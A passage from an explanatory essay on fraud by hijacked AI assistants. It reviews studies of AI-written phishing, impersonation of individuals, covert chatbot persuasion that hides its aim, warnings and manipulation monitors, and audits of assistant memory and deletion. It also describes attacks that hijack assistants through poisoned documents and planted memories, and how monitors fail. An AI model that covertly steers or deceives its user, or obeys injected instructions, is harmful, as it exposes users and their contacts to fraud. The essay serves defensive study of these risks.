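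Any one of several differences besides personalization could account for much of the jump from 12 to 54 percent. The researchers adapted the control email from spam in their own inboxes, softening it until email programs stopped blocking it. The experts' email offered a research collaboration, seemingly from a well-known academic, with a deadline and few places. The two emails therefore differed in offer, writing quality, apparent sender and pressure. To isolate personalization, the researchers would have had to send the same offer, equally well written, without the personal details.

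The comparison between the AI and the experts comes closer to testing the effect of personal details. The experts described a project broad enough to interest almost anyone at a university, while the AI wrote about each person's own projects and interests. Both got 54 percent of recipients to click, so the extra detail seems to have added nothing. However, a formatting error expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72 percent of the people who received those clicked, for reasons that are unclear. Of the other 13 people, about 5 clicked, or 38 percent. With groups this small, the true difference between the AI and the experts could be large or zero.

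### Which details help

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written for them, using progressively more personal details. When GPT-4o had only their workplace, participants said they would open the link in 31.9 percent of cases. Adding their name and job title raised this to 36.4 percent, and adding job duties left it nearly unchanged at 36.3 percent. Adding a coworker's name and a shared project raised it to 43.0 percent.

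The participants knew that every email was fake, so the survey measured only what they said they would do. Francia and colleagues chose a survey because a field trial would have meant sending deceptive messages about real colleagues to real workplaces. The same concern will probably limit future trials that use private information.

The reported odds ratio between the most and least detailed emails was 2.29, although the share of people willing to click rose by only about a third. Mentioning the coworker may explain most of that rise. Of the 358 most detailed emails, 300 mentioned the coworker, and participants would have clicked in 47.3 percent of those. The published totals imply about 21 percent for the other 58. GPT-4o determined which emails mentioned the coworker, so those emails may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the pattern agrees with the Indiana result that a familiar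 name has a large effect.

Personal details also made some participants suspicious. A third of their comments about the details gave them as a reason for suspicion, usually because they were wrong or vague. For example, one person received an email about lesson plans but did not write any. More detail also reduced reporting, which helps an attacker because an email that people only delete can still deceive their colleagues. Among the responses that rejected the link, the share choosing to report the email as phishing fell from 37 percent with the least detail to 28 percent with the most.

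None of these trials counted payments, and only Jagatic and colleagues counted passwords. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a trial in which 22 people exchanged messages with two partners, one of them secretly an AI, for a week. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade them to install an app, a bigger step than clicking a link. Both partners tried to build rapport, so the trial compares an AI with a person and cannot isolate the effect of personal details.

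### What a message costs

In Braunschweig, AI wrote 4,010 tailored emails for about 120 dollars, or 3 cents each, including web searches. Heiding and colleagues paid about 4 cents in model fees per email. Doing the same research and writing by hand took them 34 minutes per recipient.

Whether tailoring pays depends on how many clicks turn into money, which nobody in these trials measured. Heiding and colleagues borrow a figure from online marketing, where 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a sale, and assume that each successful fraud brings in 136 dollars. With the click rates from Braunschweig for people with public information, the extra income from tailoring one email would be

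$$(0.104 - 0.059) \times 0.0235 \times 136 \approx 0.14$$

or 14 cents, for a cost of 3 cents. At the lowest rate that Heiding and colleagues consider, 0.6 percent, the extra income is just under 4 cents and tailoring barely pays. The calculation also assumes that people who click on a tailored email are as likely to pay as people who click on a generic one. They might be more likely, because they already trust the sender, or less, because they were only curious.

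The expert in Braunschweig spent seven minutes on each email, which costs about $4 at the average American wage. On the same assumptions, each email would bring in 77 cents, so writing to people individually by hand makes sense only when the prize is large, such as a company's wire transfer. A firm like Gordon's used to be partly protected because it wasn't worth the effort, but at 3 cents a message, it has lost most of that protection.

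### Writing like Ruth

To deceive Gordon by email, an outsider needs messages that sound like Ruth. How well AI can imitate someone depends heavily on who is judging.

AI can imitate people well enough to convince strangers. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) found that people rated an AI's imitations of debate answers as more authentic than the answers the speakers actually gave. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, 2026) tested models on ten years of one volunteer's private messages. The volunteer's acquaintances could still tell the imitations from the real messages, but the models did much better with strangers. Gordon has read Ruth's emails for years, so the results for acquaintances are more relevant to him.

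In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), people chatted for three minutes with either someone they knew or an AI imitating that person. The best imitator was a small open model given a memory of facts about the person and further trained on their messages, which cost less than 5 dollars. It passed as the real person in 44 percent of conversations. The best of the larger commercial models, which received the memory and a sample conversation but no further training, passed in 25 percent. Participants knew they might be talking to an AI, and they were so wary that they believed the real person only 71 percent of the time.

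Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, first tested how well people recognize their friends without AI. In groups of three friends, one person chatted with the other two at once, knowing that one was imitating the other. People told them apart in 17 of 30 rounds, hardly better than guessing. Those who chose wrongly were still 72 percent confident on average.

The researchers then built an AI imitation of one of themselves from ten years of messages, an autobiography and a personality test. When the AI competed against a human impersonator, his friends and colleagues took the AI for him in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against him, they picked him as the real one in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the trial doesn't show that the AI imitates him better than a human impersonator does, or that it is as convincing as he is.

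The rules helped every impersonator because players had to discuss set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and could not test each other on shared memories. In real life, Gordon could ask Ruth about something only she would know, but a hijacked assistant with access to her mail could often look up the answer.

Software that compares writing styles is harder to fool. For each of 100 people, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three of the person's product reviews and asked for another in the same style (*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*). Their software attributed 32.5 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's reviews to the person being imitated, compared with 2.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0 and 1.5 percent for the other four models. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*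 (2026) likewise found no prompting method that consistently got past such software.

Gemini did so well largely by copying. With each of two prompts, it reused around 700 sentences word for word, whereas the reviewers repeated only 58 of their own sentences from one set of reviews to the other. Gupta and Ishihara reasonably don't count this as imitating a style, but the distinction wouldn't matter to a fraudster. If Ruth has written "Can you approve this before noon? R." many times, the most convincing way to forge a message from her is to reuse those exact words.

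Email also seems to be one of the easier kinds of writing to imitate. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models struggle to copy ordinary people's style from a few examples, but Gupta and Ishihara note that the models in that study did better with news articles and emails than with forums and blogs. The reviews in Gupta and Ishihara's own study were about 700 words long, while Ruth's messages to Gordon are a line or two, which gives a forger fewer chances to make a mistake and gives Gordon, or any software, less to judge by.

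### Mail from the real account

An outsider who controls an assistant that can send mail can write from its user's real address. Criminals have long sent phishing emails from one employee's hijacked account to other people, a practice called lateral phishing. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) examined 154 such accounts at 33 organizations. The attackers wrote to more than 100,000 people, but only 17 attackers (11 percent) are known to have taken over another account. The typical attacker among those 17 gained one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted.

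That is far below 72 percent, even though the sender's address was real. Part of the gap exists because the researchers counted a new account only if it went on to send phishing emails too, so they missed victims whose stolen passwords the attackers used for something else. The recipients also had weaker ties to the sender than the Indiana students had to their friends. Only 44 of the 154 attackers wrote to a substantial share of the people the account's owner had recently emailed. Most of the others wrote to strangers or to as many employees as they could.

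These attackers could have read the owner's mail and tailored their messages, but they rarely did. Of 180 incidents, 13 (7 percent) used a topic specific to the recipient or organization, and three addressed the recipient by name. The usual message announced a shared document or a problem with an account. The low success rate is therefore evidence about generic messages sent from real accounts, and it may explain why the attackers contacted so many people.

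In 2019, attackers had a good reason not to tailor hundreds of emails, because doing so meant hours of reading. In 2024, Bargury's Copilot demonstration showed that an assistant could do that work. With access to an employee's account, the assistant could identify the people she wrote to most and draft messages to them in her style. Neither this demonstration nor Barracuda's later wire-transfer attack had real victims.

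The evidence on deceiving a user's contacts covers parts of the attack separately, and nobody has tested them together. The Indiana experiment used a friend's name but no tailored content, the criminals of 2019 had real accounts but mostly ignored what was in them, and the imitation studies didn't ask for money. Ruth's assistant, if hijacked, could send an email from her address, in her style, about her current business with Gordon.

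### A mailbox instead of a web page

The Braunschweig trial is a reasonable guide to what a stranger with a search engine could achieve. Tailoring might raise clicks by half or double them. This doesn't mean that a hijacked assistant, which knows a hundred times as much, must be far more effective. In the trial, tailoring helped least where the software had found the most. An assistant has far more to choose from, but it also has a better model and more relevant material.

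A mailbox also contains kinds of facts that a web page about someone's work doesn't, such as what she is waiting for and from whom. Of these trials, the survey by Francia and colleagues came closest to using such facts, because participants typed in a coworker and a shared project themselves. The AI still had to invent the rest of the story, and often did it badly. In three quarters of their comments about what the emails asked them to do, participants gave the request as a reason for suspicion, in some cases because nobody at their workplace would make it by email. Ruth's assistant would not have to guess, because it has seen her real requests to Gordon.

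An assistant with access to its user's private data is also unlikely to profile the wrong person, even if some of what it has inferred about the user is wrong. By comparison, the search tool that Heiding and colleagues built profiled the wrong person in 4 percent of cases and found accurate and sufficient information for 88 percent of people.

The sender's identity mattered more than the content in these studies. A friend's name added 56 percentage points in Indiana, while tailored content added about 4.5 in Braunschweig and 11 in the survey. The three figures measure different actions by different people, two decades apart, so they support only a rough ranking. If the ranking holds, it supports the channel view in the case of Ruth, who already trusts her assistant. In Gordon's case, the assistant supplies both the trusted sender and the content.

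Click rates also don't measure how well an attacker chooses what to ask for and when, which may be the part of a fraud where private knowledge matters most. A request to Gordon needs no link or password page, only a reply of "ok".

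## Whether people notice when their own assistant works against them

Ruth Halloran has less reason to question her own assistant, which has answered her every day for a year and was usually right, than Gordon Pell has to question whether an email from Ruth is really from her. Participants in the experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues mostly missed the attacks, but they had only just started using their assistants. Someone who has used an assistant for months might trust it more and check it less, or might know it well enough to notice that something has changed.

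### Five days of advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how familiarity with an honest chatbot builds up. They had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had daily summaries, another's had a sketch based on a questionnaire, and a third's started afresh each day.

People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and rated it as more competent and more useful. These increases were just as large when the chatbot remembered nothing. Closeness over the five days averaged 4.16 without personalization, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire. If feeling close to an assistant lowers a user's guard, the assistant can lower it without a profile of her, which fits the channel view. But every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of repeated use from anything else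 that changed during the week. Nearly a tenth of those who did the first session dropped out before the last, so the results describe people willing to come back.

Memory may have led people to disclose more. A software count of the personal disclosures in their messages rose in every group, but faster with memory. The published estimates imply a rise of about 0.6 disclosures between the first and last day without personalization, and about 1.0 with memory. People in the memory group did not report sharing more than the others did, so they may not have realized it. The disclosure result was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to testing it in advance and did not correct for the number of things they looked at. The difference in the five-day average, 3.34 disclosures against 3.04, fell just short of statistical significance.

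In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan and Such (2025) instructed chatbots to extract personal information from 502 people. These chatbots obtained significantly more than ordinary ones. The most effective strategies exploited the social side of sharing and kept people's perception of risk low.

At the end of the DeepMind trial, participants had to find unusual uses for a household object while an AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. They believed that a bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Personalization did not make them accept more of the impossible suggestions, but those whose chatbot had a memory accepted, on average, 0.48 more of the plausible ones than the group without personalization. This analysis was exploratory too, and accepting a plausible suggestion isn't a mistake. But a fraudster's suggestions would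 also be plausible, so the result is worth testing properly.

Personalization at first made people less willing to follow advice. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone before they have any rapport. This cannot be the whole explanation, because on the first day the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember. It had only instructions on how to personalize, which the researchers note may have caused the difference. Willingness to follow advice then rose in every group, and by the fifth day the questionnaire group had closed roughly half of its gap.

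By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. In the groups with memory and without personalization, people had also become less comfortable asking other people than before it. This may matter more for fraud than closeness does, because mentioning a strange request to someone else is one of the simplest ways to catch a deception, and a user who asks her assistant instead loses that chance.

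### Steering that people miss

Most people fail to notice when a chatbot favours someone else's interests. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers used either a search page or a chatbot to choose an e-book to receive. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". The table shows the percentage of people who chose a sponsored book and how accurately they identified the promoted books. To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated what percentage of the books each participant named as promoted really were, counted anyone who noticed no bias as zero, and averaged the results across all participants.

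| How the system promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade and hide it | 40.7 | 9.5 |

The low scores came mainly from people who suspected nothing. Only 22.3 percent reported any bias when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, and 14.6 percent when it was also instructed to hide the persuasion. Those who did suspect something usually named the right books.

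Hiding its aim made the chatbot less persuasive. Compared with the search page, the ordinary persuading chatbot raised the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 38.8 percentage points, and the one that hid its aim raised it by 18.3. An outsider who wants to stay undetected for months may therefore have to give up about half of their influence. But these participants had little reason to be on guard. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so accepting the chatbot's recommendation was not necessarily a bad choice. After the researchers explained the steering, a net of only about 5 percent of participants in the persuasion groups switched from keeping their book to trading it for a dollar.

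*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes a study of undisclosed personalized advertising by a chatbot. Many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions. People may therefore miss an influence at the time but recognize it afterwards, when a researcher asks about it.

Liking or trusting an assistant is no sign that it is honest. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it. In the stock trial by Rahman and colleagues, tailored advice changed people's choices without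 changing how they rated the AI. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs in the conspiracy study, but correcting a belief doesn't recover money someone has already paid.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

If people rarely notice covert influence, an outsider who hijacks an assistant might use it to influence the user gradually. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested gradual influence on political opinion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

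Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. In standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36. The open conversation was therefore about ten times as effective by this measure, rather than the roughly twenty times suggested by the percentage points.

The covert chatbot used one fact about each person, the opinion it had to argue against. The paper's abstract mentions no other personal information, so the trial is evidence that slow covert persuasion in general has little effect, but not that a version using someone's emails would be equally weak. The small effect also doesn't mean that people noticed what the chatbot was doing. Economic policy may not have come up often, and, as the bookshop results suggest, an argument mild enough to go unnoticed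 may be too mild to change a mind.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), which appeared a week before the trial, argued that AI's persuasive power in studies does not carry over to the real world. The trial supports that argument for politics. A likely reason, according to Velez and colleagues, is that a chatbot can't force its user into an openly persuasive conversation. In a fraud it may not need to, because Ruth will ask on her own how to pay the care home.

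Slowly changing someone's opinion is a different task from getting one fraudulent request past them. An assistant trying to change Ruth's view of an economic policy has to compete with years of news, conversations and settled loyalties. It only has to supply one false detail to divert a payment she already wants to make, because she has no prior belief about the care home's account number and may not hear it from anyone else.

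The same average effect also matters more when covert advice targets payments than when it targets opinions. Suppose, for illustration, that the advice changes the decision of one user in a hundred. Among 1,000 users, ten changed opinions about economic policy are worth little to anyone, but ten payments of 3,000 dollars come to 30,000 dollars.

Fraud is harder in other ways. People are probably more careful with their savings than with a survey answer, and a bank may question a payment to a new payee. So the eight-week trial doesn't show that a fraudulent request would succeed, and its small effect is a poor estimate of how often one would.

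Some experiments have measured actions instead of opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which covers 14,779 people, conversations with AI raised the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. How much the conversations changed people's attitudes did not predict how much they changed what people did. If that holds more widely, a trial that measures only opinions can't be used to predict whether people will make payments.

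*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested a situation closer to fraud. Participants, who had a financial incentive to choose well, chose between two providers of the same virtual index fund. The providers' fees differed so that one was worse for the amount each person had decided to invest, however the market moved. When a chatbot was instructed to promote the worse provider, the share of participants choosing the better one was 29.3 percentage points lower than among people without advice. The chatbot had no shared history with participants, so bad advice on one confusing choice can work without a long relationship. However, a fee comparison is harder to check than an account number, which Ruth could compare with an old invoice.

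### What covert accounts did with inferred traits

The eight-week trial does not show what a covert AI does when it has more to work with than one opinion. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Language models read users' posting histories and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, and in one version of the experiment the accounts used these guesses in their replies. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and scrapped the study after a public backlash.

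Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. Of these, 46.1 percent referred to somebody's identity, such as their race, politics or profession, and the account claimed an identity of its own in 42.9 percent. About a fifth did both. The account appealed to direct personal experience, which an AI account cannot have had, in 64.7 percent of the comments, but cited training or professional qualifications in only 3.9 percent. It disagreed with the other person or corrected them in 93.3 percent, so flattery was not its main method.

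The 46.1 percent covers more than comments that used an inferred trait, because Jaidka and Ahmed counted any explicit reference to such a characteristic. Their examples include "teenagers" and "American tourists", where the account was discussing the topic rather than describing the reader. The released archive also doesn't show which comments came from the personalized version. How much personal information the accounts used is also disputed. The researchers maintained that they had used only broad demographic attributes, but the news site The Decoder reported that this did not fully match their preregistered plan, which included instructions for the AI to use personal information.

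The analysis therefore shows more about how covert accounts gain trust than about how they exploit a profile. Because the accounts were strangers, they often invented personal histories that seemed to qualify them to give an opinion. A hijacked assistant wouldn't need to do this with Ruth, who already trusts it. With Gordon, it could speak as Ruth and refer to experiences she really had.

### Labels and warnings

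Labeling a chatbot as an AI, in line with European law since August 2026, does little to protect people from its arguments. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a campaign's chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label was largely redundant, since at least 98 percent of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

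Knowing that they are talking to an AI may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they came from a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and moved further toward its position, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind. The label trial found no such increase, but nearly everyone in it knew about the AI with or without the label, so it could not test whether knowing made a difference.

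Showing people the chatbot's instructions did reduce its influence. A third group in the label trial also saw these instructions, including the position the chatbot would argue for and an order not to reveal its goal. Support then rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much. These people found the conversation more manipulative and reported arguing back more, but were not detectably angrier. They learned about the chatbot's purpose, method and concealment all at once, so it is unclear which made them harder to persuade.

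Even a general warning can make people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with an AI, some participants read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. This warning reduced the change in people's political attitudes by about 46 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 33 to 58. Also telling some participants which position the AI would argue for made no detectable difference, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

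The absolute reduction was smaller than the percentage suggests, because the AI had not moved people very far. The warnings, general and specific together, reduced the movement by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People's general trust in AI fell by less than a point, which could easily be due to chance.

Disclosure had much less effect in the trials where people had to choose something. In the bookshop, the warning and the "Sponsored" labels reduced the share choosing a sponsored book only from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Greubel and colleagues found that their chatbot was just as effective when people knew it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. The difference may be because a person who distrusts an AI about politics can keep the opinion she already had, though no trial has tested this explanation directly. Someone who can't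 work out which fund is cheaper has no such opinion, and knowing that the adviser may be biased doesn't help her work it out. If the explanation is right, warnings would protect Ruth least on the decisions where she most depends on the assistant.

Warnings can also make people resist accurate corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. A short message saying that the AI was biased against the participant's party reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 28 percent, and participants who read it pushed back more.

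### A warning that does not depend on the assistant

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew what the chatbot was doing and decided what to tell people. A hijacked assistant would not disclose whom it was working for, and its maker would usually not know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that disclosing a chatbot's purpose depends on what the company or campaign running it reports. In a hijacking, even an honest company would report the wrong purpose, so any warning has to come from a source other than the company's disclosure.

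Ruth's employer or bank could give her a general warning without knowing about any particular attack. But Orchinik and Rand showed their warning just before a single conversation, and Ruth uses her assistant every day. A notice she has seen two hundred times will probably have less effect.

A general warning may also do little to help people notice when an assistant's work is wrong. It seems to make people give less weight to an AI's arguments, so their opinions move less. But in the experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues, most people missed what was wrong with the assistant's work despite a warning. Being a little more sceptical about an account number doesn't help Ruth unless she checks it.

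A separate program could watch the conversation and warn the user during it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that does this with 488 people who asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. The interface marked manipulative wording in the model's replies, named the tactic and the incentive behind it, and kept a summary of the whole conversation. The beliefs of people who had the interface shifted 78 percent less toward the hidden objective than those of people without it.

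In 12 interviews about an early version, people read short tags placed directly under a message but rarely used a detailed panel beside the chat, which they found overwhelming. The researchers gave the model its hidden objective themselves, whereas a monitor in a real product would have to infer an unknown outsider's objective and would sometimes be wrong.

If hijacked replies are rare, a monitor's false alarms could outnumber its real ones. As an invented example, suppose an outsider controls 100 out of every million replies, and a monitor flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the honest ones. The monitor would raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Users would have good reason to ignore the alarms.

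Smith and colleagues designed their interface to catch emotional manipulation, such as flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority. It could help Ruth if the assistant used her fear about the late tax return to rush her into a payment. But if the assistant gave her the wrong account number in its usual tone, the interface would have no manipulative wording to mark.

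## Limiting what an assistant may keep and use about its user

If people rarely notice that an assistant is working against them, it may be safer to limit the information a hijacker can get from it. An outsider who controls Ruth Halloran's assistant can use only what it has stored or can look up. If the assistant never stored her fear about the late tax return and cannot search the chats in which she mentioned it, the outsider would have to learn about that fear some other way to exploit it.

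An assistant that knows nothing about Ruth can still give her a false account number, so withholding personal facts cannot make a hijacking harmless. It reduces the loss by at most $V$, the value of the profile to the outsider. With the invented figures used earlier to compare the three views, removing the whole profile would cut the loss by 60 percent on the profile view, 25 percent on the theft view and about 5 percent on the channel view.

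### Which facts fit which message

Removing the whole profile would also make the assistant much less useful, so designers need a way to tell which facts a job requires. Many of them use contextual integrity, the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory that information should flow only in ways that fit its setting. Under this theory, no fact is private or public in itself. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) lists the five elements that the theory uses to describe each flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition on which someone shared it, such as confidentiality.

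Suppose Ruth also has epilepsy, and her assistant's memory holds both the diagnosis and the two months of unpaid care fees. A hospital appointment on Thursday clashes with a meeting with a supplier, so she asks the assistant to email the supplier and propose another day. The assistant is the sender, the supplier is the recipient and Ruth is the subject. The only type of information the supplier needs is when she is free. She mentioned the diagnosis to get help preparing for the appointment, and the debt to get help with a letter to the care home. Neither purpose covers telling a supplier. The assistant can write that Ruth has another appointment on Thursday, but not that she is seeing a neurologist.

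The answer depends on the recipient. The hospital needs to know the diagnosis but not the debt, and the care home needs the reverse. It also depends on whom the information is about. If the assistant adds that Gordon Pell will be in Calgary that day, it passes on something he told Ruth for another purpose.

The theory fits less well when a hijacked assistant uses the debt to frighten Ruth herself. The assistant is sending a fact about Ruth to Ruth, so four of the five elements look normal. Only the condition is wrong, because she shared the fact to get help and an outsider is using it to pressure her. Researchers who test assistants against contextual integrity mostly count facts that reach the wrong recipient, so their results are better evidence about leaks than about manipulation of the user.

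### Not collecting

One way to limit what an assistant keeps is for it not to store a fact at all. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) measured how much assistants do store by auditing ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. The researchers opened free accounts for two invented people, each with about 83 personal attributes whose values were odd enough that an assistant was unlikely to guess them. In one version of the test, the invented people mentioned these attributes in ordinary chats without asking the assistant to remember anything. In the other, they pasted in text, such as an email of their own, that contained the attributes along with phrases like "remember this". The researchers then deleted the chats, leaving only the memory, and checked which attributes the assistant could still produce.

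The table gives the percentage of attributes each assistant kept and the percentage its memory page showed the user. The first two figures for Replika follow from the published averages.

| Assistant | Kept after ordinary chats | Kept after pasted text | Shown to the user after ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7 | 84.3 | 39.8 |
| Replika | 59.0 | 47.0 | 38.6 |
| Copilot | 39.8 | 65.1 | 0 |
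| Gemini | 33.7 | 44.6 | 0 |
| Claude | 31.3 | 47.0 | 25.3 |

After ordinary chats, ChatGPT kept 67 of the 83 attributes, including all the financial ones and 91 percent of those about health, but showed the user only 33. Claude kept the fewest, but also kept all the financial ones. It kept no identifiers, such as phone numbers, after ordinary chats, but kept half of them after the pasted text. So a stray "remember" in a document can make an assistant store things its user never meant it to keep.

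Small differences between assistants mean little because the comparison used only two invented people. Some of the figures are probably out of date, because Anthropic moved its users to a new memory system around that time and Google introduced its Memory summary only in November.

Even if an assistant stored nothing, a hijacker could still read the current conversation and search any connected account. He could still find the care home's payment reminders in Ruth's mailbox, for example. He would lose what she had told only the assistant in earlier conversations, such as how much she dreads Gordon finding out about the tax return, and these details are probably the most useful for putting pressure on her.

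Users can already keep single conversations out of memory. ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories, but they can draw on existing ones unless the user opts out before starting, and she can't change that choice later. Claude's incognito chats neither use memory nor add to it, though Anthropic retains them for 30 days by default. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for up to 72 hours and, according to Android Authority, makes connected apps unavailable in them. All of these require Ruth to know in advance that a conversation will become sensitive, which she may not, because she might start by asking how to calculate a penalty and end up confessing something halfway through.

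### Deleting after a time

Limiting how long an assistant keeps facts about its user would leave a hijacker with a less detailed profile. Microsoft keeps Copilot conversations for 18 months unless the user deletes them sooner, and Google lets Gemini users change how long their activity is kept before it is automatically deleted.

Jarin and colleagues also tested whether deletion works. They deleted both the chats and the memory, waited 48 hours, and asked about each attribute again. The table shows how often the assistant gave the right value, in percent. "Before" means the chats were gone but the memory remained.

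| Assistant | Ordinary chats: before | After | Pasted text: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 | 26.7 | 45.5 | 28.3 |
| Copilot | 24.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemini | 10.3 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| Claude | 10.1 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 5.0 |

Deletion removed most of what Claude and Gemini had retained about the user, but ChatGPT still answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly, including ones about an illness and an estrangement from parents. Replika was still right in 13.4 percent of cases after ordinary chats and 17.8 percent after pasted text. Oddly, deletion did almost nothing for Copilot in one version of the test and worked almost completely in the other.

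Some of this may be delay rather than failure. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems. When a user stops ChatGPT from referring to past chats, OpenAI may take up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT learned from them. The researchers waited 48 hours, which may have been too short. Still, a user who deletes her data because she suspects an intruder would want it gone sooner.

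Other controls appear to delete information but do not. When a ChatGPT user selects "Don't mention this again", the assistant refers to the fact less often, but the original chat or email remains. Google tells users who want to remove something Gemini learned from a connected app to both delete the chats that contain it and disconnect the app, because otherwise Gemini may find it again.

Even if an assistant reliably deleted everything after 90 days, it would still hold the recent facts that a fraudster needs most, such as that Gordon flies on Thursday, that the supplier's invoice came this week, or that the care fees are two months behind. The limit would protect older secrets, and it would also remove planted memories. In the *Trojan Hippo* tests, some attacks still worked after 100 harmless sessions, which an expiry date could prevent.

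The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already allows an organization to process only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose (data minimization) and to keep data that identifies people only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). Jarin and colleagues want regulators to apply existing rights of access and deletion to everything about a user that can influence an assistant's later behaviour, and to encourage makers to leave memory off until the user turns it on. Anthropic, for example, has memory on by default for Claude's free and individual paid plans.

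The minimization rule restrains an assistant more when its maker defines the purpose narrowly. An assistant plainly doesn't need to know about Ruth's epilepsy to sort a roofing firm's invoices, but if its purpose is to personalize any reply she may ask for, almost any fact about her could turn out to be useful.

### Separate memories for separate parts of life

Ruth's assistant could store what it knows about her work, health and family separately. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a light form of this. Software often gives the model all of a user's memories in one list. The researchers had a model sort the list under headings such as health, finance and employment, let it add other headings, and changed nothing else.

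PersistBench is a set of test requests that come with stored memories. Without the headings, memories from an unrelated part of the user's life improperly influenced 56.2 percent of replies on average across seven models. The headings reduced this by 8.8 percentage points. Failures to use a relevant memory also fell slightly, from 23.3 to 20.7 percent, so the headings did not make the replies less useful. But they only help when the model is working as intended, because all the memories are still in the context, where a hijacker can use them.

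A real barrier keeps the other memories out of the context. Each project in Claude has its own memory, and ChatGPT offers a project-only memory that stops chats inside and outside a project from referring to each other. If Ruth kept the firm's business in such a project, an assistant hijacked there by a supplier's poisoned invoice could not draw on her chats about epilepsy. It could still draw on the late tax return, which belongs to her work and is more useful for defrauding the firm. Users also cannot put barriers wherever they like. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* relays a report that, while memory is on, no setting separates the memory of Claude's chats from that of Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks.

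Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, divides memory by audience instead of by subject. Each fact carries a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it, and the fact may enter the context of a later conversation only if

$$W \subseteq A$$

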